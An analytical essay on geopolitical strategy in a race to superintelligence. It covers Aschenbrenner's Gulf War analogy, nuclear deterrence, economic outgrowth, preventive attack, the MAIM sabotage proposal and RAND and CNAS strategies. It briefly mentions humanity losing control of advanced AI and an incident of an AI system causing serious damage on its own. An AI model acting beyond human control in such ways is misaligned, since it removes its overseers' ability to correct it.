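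Suppose two countries follow the same path to superintelligence six months apart. While progress is rapid, the leader's advantage in capability would grow even though its lead stayed at six months. It might have an AI that outdoes every scientist when its rival has one that can only assist a good scientist. Once progress levels off, their systems would be almost the same. To extend its six-month lead, the leader would need something the rival could not reproduce, such as a much larger supply of chips.

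A rival might shorten its path to superintelligence by distilling the leader's models or stealing their weights. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026) describes eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is really racing. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, being first could bring lasting advantages, and if China is also racing, the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If superintelligence is easy to copy, a single national champion would add little security, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The essay still favours a defensive race in that case, because being even briefly behind could leave a country exposed. It treats a permanent lead as the extreme case and does not assume one.

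### The comparison with the Gulf War

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a lead in military technology can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and its troop and tank numbers roughly matched or exceeded those of the American-led coalition. Attacking such positions would normally take three to five times the defender's numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Its guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights were enough to produce this result, though none of them was beyond anyone's understanding.

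Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then give as large a military advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion were very fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because superhuman hacking alone could shut down a military built before superintelligence.

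The Gulf War is good evidence that an army that looks strong on paper can collapse against better technology, but weaker evidence that a lead in research would be decisive. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. It then spent months shipping them to the region and more than five weeks bombing before the 100-hour ground war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition only wanted to drive it out of Kuwait, a much smaller aim than imposing its will on Iraq, let alone on China.

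A defender who knew what was coming might also do better than Iraq did. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* describes how an army can spread out, hide, and give up territory to gain time, which makes breakthroughs exceptionally difficult. An AGI might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose soldiers and machines. The paper similarly argues that an AGI could be better at cyberwar than anyone today and still leave its enemy able to fight.

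### What a six-month lead would buy

James Fearon, a political scientist, explains why there would be a delay between inventing a weapon and having it. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, people would still have to build the factories, settle disagreements over thousands of small decisions, and train a military to use the drones. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, and that a country's ability to do this probably depends more on its government and society than on the AI.

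A simple example shows how the time needed to build and deploy a weapon affects a lead. One country automates its research six months before another. Automation makes each country's research ten times faster, so six months of work achieves what would normally take five years. Each country spends its first six months after automating on designing the same weapon, then needs two years to build and deploy it.

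| Month | The leader | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automates its research | Still works at normal speed |
| 6 | Finishes the design | Automates its research |
| 12 | Is building the weapon | Finishes the same design |
| 30 | Has the weapon in service | Is still building it |
| 36 | Has a newer weapon in service | Has the first weapon in service |

The leader has the weapon to itself for six months. It also stays ahead afterwards, because in month 36 it can deploy what it had designed by month 12, after ten years' worth of research. But its forces are then only five years ahead of its rival's, compared with the coalition's 20 to 30 years over Iraq in Aschenbrenner's example. To match that advantage, the leader would need to be two to three years ahead, or to do research at 40 to 60 times the normal speed. At the tenfold rate, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would equal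 10 to 20 years of ordinary research.

The delay also gives the rival time to prepare. By month 12, the rival has designed the same weapon and knows how it works. The leader can't use the weapon for another 18 months, so the rival will be ready if it can put a countermeasure in place by then.

Now suppose that AI and robots cut the building time from two years to three months. The leader has the weapon in month 9 and the rival has it in month 15, so the leader still has it alone for six months. But the rival finishes its own design three months after the leader has deployed the weapon, which is too late to prepare. This makes the six-month lead more dangerous, and so does the leader's ability to build far more weapons in that time than it could have with slower factories.

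Software doesn't need a factory, so a leader that designed a cyberweapon by month 6 could use it that day, and the rival would have no equivalent until month 12. A cyberattack is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to matter militarily, though the target could repair some of the damage.

The leader's options in those six months depend on how ruthless it is. It could attack the rival's armed forces, which would be extremely risky if the rival had nuclear weapons. It could threaten to attack unless the rival gave in, but the rival would need to hold out for only six months. The United States failed to prevent a Soviet bomb during its four years as the only nuclear power. Or the leader could wreck the rival's data centres. If this set the rival's AI research back by two years, the lead would grow from six months to two and a half years, equivalent to 25 years of ordinary research.

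In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the winner would use its lead to stop every other AI programme by threats or force, making its position permanent. Aschenbrenner would rather have the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. If a democracy had a six-month lead and kept working without attacking anyone, its rival would deploy the same weapon six months after it did. A short lead is therefore most likely to be decisive for a country willing to use force while the lead lasts. A rival that expected this would have a reason to strike first, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence by sabotage.

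### Disarming a nuclear power

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence a more important question than who would build it. Deterrence depends on the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why no country can safely remove an enemy's ability to do this today. An attacker does not know where all of an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers are, and its missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy the enemy's silos before the missiles inside launch.

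Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It might reveal where submarines are hiding or pinpoint every mobile launcher on land. It might produce deceptions so elaborate that a government could not tell what was happening. Or it might help design a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Aschenbrenner goes further and thinks it likely that superintelligence could eliminate an adversary's nuclear deterrent. Besides better sensors, he imagines millions of mouse-sized drones that would slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

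Aschenbrenner supports the claim about missile defence by citing an Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of roughly 300 drones and missiles. More than half of these were slow drones, which are easier to shoot down than ballistic missiles. A 99% interception rate is excellent against ordinary explosives, but if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 300, a defence would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.98%, assuming that interceptions are independent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build a missile shield during the Cold War, failed despite heavy spending.

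Fearon replies that AGI is unlikely to make either a disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy several submarines at once, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons. Even with excellent sensors, thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If a strike depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the whole strike would have about a 37% chance of success. More fundamentally, Fearon doubts that even an AGI could estimate such odds reliably without real test data.

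The defender can also make the attacker's job harder by adding decoys and keeping bombers in the air. If submarines were no longer safe in the ocean, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces. A country could guard against hacking by isolating its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks, and even a successful attack on its communications would probably disable them only temporarily.

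Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors that track them. A frightened country might also stop relying on missiles and instead hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into the enemy's territory in advance. Fearon notes that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

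Fearon responds to the objection that a superintelligence would find a way around all of this. He argues that people can't discuss policy if they may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. He thinks racing would make little sense in that case anyway, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He also points to things that no amount of intelligence can do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between plans of attack, an enemy's AI cannot know the choice before the order goes out.

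Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons limit a stronger country. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a far smaller economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has had no noticeable success in making it give up its weapons. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a test of strength, because the side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House official, similarly conclude that even a rival with a massive lead in AGI cannot fully impose its will on a country that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike.

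Fearon makes a strong case that superintelligence would not automatically bring a strategic monopoly, but the case depends on countries having time to adapt. A country can quickly put more of its bombers in the air, but it needs years to build a new kind of submarine or torpedo. If the threat appeared within months, it would have to rely on the forces it already had. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against a country that had not yet adapted. The countermeasures are also dangerous. Missiles that nobody can contact after launch cannot be called back, and hiding a nuclear weapon near an enemy port creates a high risk of an accident.

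Fearon's argument also does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. He expects AGI to help its first users take or defend territory from non-nuclear opponents, and sometimes to take less vital territory from nuclear ones. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Subnuclear dominance would matter a great deal to Taiwan even if neither China nor the United States could disarm the other.

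### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, if its economy grew so much faster than the others that they became negligible in comparison. Davidson (2025) examines this possibility for Forethought in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* and describes the conclusions as tentative.

If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output, and so on. Its growth rate then rises as its economy grows, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.

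Suppose, using invented numbers, that one bloc has 60% of world output and another has 40%, and that each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger bloc starts out growing 6% a year and the smaller 4%. The larger bloc's share of world output rises to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15, and 98% after 16.5. As Davidson acknowledges, most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and without that acceleration there is no reason for the shares to diverge like this.

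Trade makes the argument harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade without it and outgrow it. To prevent that, the United States would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this plausible, since a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. They would still suffer if they cut off trade, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a country might accept a sharp fall in output if its economy could then double every year or faster.

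Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries could copy the leader. The leader has to discover everything for itself, while others can take apart its robots or distil its models. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Workers in a German factory might use an American AI to learn how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the United States would have to stop its companies from making these sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run.

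Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow the autocracies. Another possibility is that a small group takes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to control the economy. An ordinary American government would find it difficult to shut out other democracies to gain dominance, because many Americans would object. Withholding technology from other countries to make an economic lead decisive is therefore hard to reconcile with the values that are supposed to justify the lead.

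A bloc could also make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that was far ahead when large-scale solar power in space became possible might capture almost all of the sun's output. It is unclear why its rivals would allow this. Fearon's argument applies here as well, because an enormous economy would bring great influence, and perhaps control of space, but would not by itself let a country invade or coerce a rival that still had nuclear missiles.

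### How a leader could lose power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) makes a more general case that AGI would not turn into dominance by itself. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and then asks how the United States or China could gain or lose power from it. It finds five ways:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
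- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- the political effects of all this change

A government would race to get only the first three. A country that lost control of its AI would be worse off for having been first, and one that automated millions of jobs without a plan might face enough unrest to undo its gains. Amadori and colleagues note that the winner of a race may not be able to keep its own politics stable.

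To gain anything, a country also has to find tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS warns that this will sometimes be unworkable. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and criticises national security officials who treat it as a sprint to AGI. On that view, a country that reached AGI a year late but adopted it twice as well could end up ahead. But adoption can also entrench a lead. Another RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", which arises when a country uses its AI widely and reinvests the proceeds in better AI, so its lead keeps growing.

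CNAS divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. These phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot tell that it has arrived. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if a country that comes second can still recover. It may hold for AGI but not for superintelligence, which could presumably guard itself much better and would leave less time for theft.

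### Planning without knowing the answer

*A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND paper of September 2026, discusses what the United States should do while nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper's seven basic strategies, which fall into three groups, in *Import AI 473*.

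| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress other programmes |
| Coexistence | Co-development | Lead a consortium that includes China, with pooled compute and shared governance |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above certain thresholds, with verification |
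| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Denial | Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive with control over their lives |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Let markets and rapid improvement make AI safe |

RAND's choice among these strategies depends on five uncertainties: how soon AI will become so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits, whether humans and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether one country can suppress another's AI programme, for instance by denying it technology. If the danger is close, RAND favours strategies that buy time. Acting alone may be sensible if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States expects to keep it, but if such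 an advantage is impossible, no country can use AI to dictate terms to the world.

Treating each uncertainty as a yes-or-no question gives 32 possible situations. The dominance strategy seems to need at least three favourable answers: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States can suppress its rivals, and that humans can live safely with what it builds. Only 4 of the 32 situations meet all three conditions. The situations are not equally likely, so the probability of meeting all three cannot be read as one in eight, but a country that committed to dominance now would be assuming at least these three answers.

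RAND therefore recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. It would invest in AI safety, learn to track advanced AI and compute at home and abroad, and develop technology to verify agreements. It would also modernise its security institutions, prepare emergency plans, and help citizens and companies cope with disruption. Most of these investments would be useful under several of the strategies. For example, a way to verify what happens in a data centre would support either a moratorium or a joint project with China, and emergency plans would help almost regardless of who was ahead. Clark compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes, and thinks it is closest to the acceleration strategy.

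This is sensible advice for a government that does not know which world it is in, but pursuing one option can undermine another. During a long halt, the United States might lose the lead it would need for dominance, while an attempt at dominance might destroy the trust needed for a moratorium or a joint project. The United States can keep the dominance strategy available only by staying at or near the front of AI development, which Beijing may find hard to distinguish from a bid for dominance.

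## How rivals would respond, and whether deterrence would hold

If China came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it could respond in several ways, some of them at the same time:

- speed up its own AI research
- steal American research and model weights
- sabotage American AI projects
- go to war
- bargain for limits on both sides, or for a share of the benefits
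- accept second place

Most arguments for racing assume that China will speed up its own development and steal technology during the race, then bargain or give in once it has lost. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan takes a lot for granted about China's response. He seems to assume that the United States could build superintelligence without provoking a war, and could then either frighten Beijing into accepting American terms or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

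China might not want to interfere. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China could act as a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use. Spying would be a priority, but sabotage would be counterproductive because it would delay the research that China hoped to copy. However, a fast follower needs the gap to stay small and needs enough chips to run whatever it steals. If Chinese leaders lost confidence in either condition, sabotage and war would look more attractive.

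### How a race could lead to war

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safe make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. If a government can't tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack, it tends to assume the worst. Judging a rival's intentions is harder with AI because outsiders can't see data, code and private computing clusters as easily as they can count missiles. Suppose the United States puts its best laboratories under military security because it fears Chinese theft. Chinese intelligence loses sight of what the laboratories are training and may conclude that they are preparing a sudden leap. China then hides and expands its own work, which seems to confirm American fears.

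A fast shift in power also creates a danger of preventive attack, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose China thinks it would have an even chance of holding its own in a conflict today. If that chance falls by one percentage point a year, China loses little by waiting and can reconsider next year. But if it will fall to almost nothing within a year, this year may be China's last opportunity to fight on roughly even terms.

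Both countries would do better with a deal than with a war, but an American promise would have the same weakness as Amodei's offer to share benefits, since a dominant country could withdraw it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney considers whether the United States could solve this problem by building the promise into its AI. The AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to create a successor without the same safeguard. He thinks the United States might be unwilling to accept such a tight constraint. China would also need some way to check that the safeguard was there.

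Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence. The race could lead to war, or the United States could lose it, since at most one country can win. Past arms races carried both of these risks. The third risk, which is new, is that humanity could lose control of what the winner builds. Every country would then lose, including those that never raced.

A race could also cause a war that nobody had planned. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker country that was losing ground might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, is a precedent. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of such decisions, but it is less clear that all nuclear powers would.

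Uncertainty about who is stronger adds to the danger. Tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two countries could enter a confrontation each believing it had a good chance of winning. One of them might also not know that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

### Whether a nuclear power would attack

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would go to war over AI. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so policymakers may dismiss the threat as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Above all, both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other to stop something that looks as harmless as training a computer program.

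They also describe how this restraint could fail. The United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. AI could also worsen existing disputes. Taiwan, which Beijing claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

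According to Mueller, the race would lead to war only if it gave a leader a motive to use force and deterrence then failed, meaning the leader decided an attack was worth its risks. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe. Fearon may be right that AGI would not let anyone disarm a nuclear power, but a government that thought he was wrong might still attack.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A plausible explanation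 is that a country that already has AGI knows what AGI can do and may have better weapons, while a country that is behind has to guess. If they are right, deterring China from attacking deals with only part of the problem, because the winner of the race would be more likely to attack.

Clark draws a dilemma from this research in his newsletter Import AI. Telling policymakers how powerful AI may become seems obviously better than leaving them uninformed, but leaders who believe it are also more likely to consider a preventive attack. Doubt about superintelligence may therefore be keeping the peace now, and that protection would weaken as the evidence grew.

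### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM as a way to manage this danger. States might not bid for AI dominance if they expected rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. The three reason that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival controls it and becomes overwhelmingly strong or loses control of it, so the state has good reason to disable the project before it finishes.

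A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it saw something alarming, it could interfere with them covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become the default as countries realise what is at stake. It also recommends that governments make MAIM more stable by discussing which AI projects they would consider intolerable, agreeing on the steps of escalation, and opening data centres to some form of inspection.

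Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project. Such a project could succeed only if other nuclear powers stood by while the United States either gained lasting power over them or endangered everyone by losing control of the AI, and the three do not believe that those powers would. A rival would still have reason to fear the gap in capability if the same work were divided among several companies. A single project might alarm it more, however, because it would make the government's intentions clear.

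*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To stay competitive, a country uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and makes sure it can get chips even if it loses access to Taiwan. Under this strategy, the United States would keep competing but would not try to reach superintelligence alone.

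### Whether a rival could see the trigger

A state's threat to sabotage a rival's project is useful only if the state can tell when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, tested MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger an attack. A country must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and describe it clearly.

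The main red line that Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that AI companies would approach this gradually. If AI did 70% of the research last year, 80% this year and 90% next year, no single increase would seem to justify an attack. Abecassis also notes that developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and that they often improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government has to judge a model's capabilities with less information than its developers have.

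Whether deterrence would hold depends heavily on how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice the recursion, one month to be sure and one month to decide what to do. If the recursion takes a year, the rival has eight months left to act. If it takes three weeks, the red line is useless because the recursion ends before the rival notices it. Hendrycks and Khoja write in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that most projections range from months to years. Abecassis thinks a faster recursion is plausible enough to worry about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the original proposal allowed.

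Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it do so. It could instead threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but this would be blackmail, which states have good reasons to resist.

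Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. The United States has never specified exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be before it responded with force, and no rival has tested that threshold. Courts also apply vague standards such as "reasonable" every day. If talks fail to make a line clear, mild sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed one.

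The power grid is a weaker comparison than it looks, because a cyberattack that blacked out half the country would be obvious, and only the American response would be uncertain. With AI, it may also be unclear whether anything has happened that calls for a response.

Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman fear that this uncertainty would make governments dangerously nervous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their warning that each side would examine the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack even without a declared policy of sabotage. But if both countries announced that they were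 ready to sabotage each other, each would have more reason to expect an attack and to strike first.

### Whether sabotage would work

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a retaliatory strike would almost certainly do terrible damage. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotaging an AI project offers no such certainty, since a country could rebuild its data centres, protect them underground or spread its training across many sites. MIRI adds that a developer could restart a disrupted training run from an earlier saved version. For these reasons Abecassis expects sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, as happened in exercises he has taken part in. Physical attacks would be more destructive, but Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

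Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much more vulnerable than this. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the fragile supply chains for advanced chips for months or years. Defending all of this would take time and money that a country would otherwise put into research.

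They also deny that sabotage has to stop a project completely, and simple arithmetic supports this. If the United States is nine months ahead and sabotage delays it by six months, its lead shrinks to three. China may not need to prevent an American superintelligence if it can have its own soon afterwards. But sabotage protects the weaker side only if it does more damage than the retaliation. If the United States responds by delaying China's research by six months too, the lead returns to nine months and both countries are more hostile than before.

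MIRI's deeper objection is that the threat of delay may be too weak to deter anyone. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently secure, and feared destruction if a rival built it first, would probably accept a delay of some months and carry on. To change its mind, the rival would have to threaten much broader harm. MAIM would then rely on punishment rather than on blocking the project, and deterrence by punishment is usually more likely to lead to escalation.

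### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney, then researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think a country threatened with sabotage might be able to deter it. In 2018 the American government indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer to risk American domination later than a nuclear war now, and if American leaders expected this, they would ignore China's threats of sabotage.

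Hendrycks and Khoja's own example supports this objection. If vague nuclear threats have protected the American power grid, they might protect American data centres as well.

China could reduce the risk of retaliation by acting secretly. Mueller writes that threats of retaliation do little to deter a state that expects its attack to remain hidden, and Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Secret, limited attacks are therefore the most credible, but they are also likely to cause the shortest delays. An attack large enough to set American AI back by years would be hard to disguise and carry the greatest risk of war.

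Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. These efforts show that a government will use sabotage and force to prevent a dangerous shift in power. However, unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

The lack of sabotage so far is also some evidence against MAIM as a prediction. In 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging rival AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Mazarr finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect military and intelligence agencies to understand the stakes before the public does, partly because their job is to prepare for attacks on rivals.

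### What a country would gain by complying

Deterrence also requires that a country be better off if it obeys. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that halting AI development would leave a country about as badly off as suffering the attack, because it would lose its programme either way. It might as well continue and hope that the attack failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja would forbid only the riskiest kinds of development, such as a recursion, so a country that obeyed could still train useful models and sell them. This answers the objection, but such a narrow ban is hard to monitor, which brings back the problem of the trigger. Abecassis prefers a much broader ban, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation years before it led to superintelligence, but every country would have to wait longer for the medical and economic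 benefits of AI.

A country that complied would also want to know that its rival was holding back. Delaney expects the United States to retaliate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make a joint slowdown easier for American leaders to agree to. Both governments would then need a reliable way to check on each other, or each would be tempted to break the agreement first.

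Even a stable agreement would have a drawback for supporters of a democratic lead. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would preserve the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. The United States could instead protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

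The two approaches require opposite policies on security. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM should want data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and disrupt it without missiles. Weak security conflicts with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, because it would also help criminals and terrorists steal a model. Letting inspectors in would avoid the conflict, but rivals would first have to agree to inspections.

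### How likely MAIM is to work

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates a probability for each, given that the earlier ones are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

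Multiplying these probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. It would be 51% if each were 80%, and about 13% if each were 50%.

The same estimates also imply a 17% chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States carries on regardless. The chance that China attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and Delaney gives a 40% chance that the United States refuses to back down if that happens. Not all of these cases would end in a major war, but they are the ones most likely to. On these numbers, MAIM leads to a dangerous confrontation about twice for every three times it slows the race.

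Someone could accept these odds and still favour MAIM. Delaney writes that forcing the United States to slow down could be worth a considerable risk of escalation if researchers need a long pause to solve alignment. The risk is much harder to justify if alignment turns out to be fairly easy and a nuclear war would be about as bad as losing control of AI.

### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

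Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will let one country dominate the other. On this view, the greater danger is a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or an AI system causing serious damage on its own. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident fits this description well. Attacking Chinese data centres would do little to prevent such emergencies.

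His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together against dangers that both fear.
- The United States would improve its intelligence about AI progress abroad and about accidents and misuse.
- It would go on investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind.
- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society much better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

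Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He argues that the Cold War peace held because neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. A country that could absorb an attack and still respond would have less reason to panic when a rival made progress.

He admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. His strategy also depends heavily on progress being gradual. If an intelligence explosion gave one country a large lead within months, the other would have to accept defeat to keep a promise not to interfere. Mazarr accepts that a single, sharp threshold would change the situation, but he doubts one will appear.

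*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it with the ability to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, even if those weapons change quickly. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster however fast AGI arrives and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

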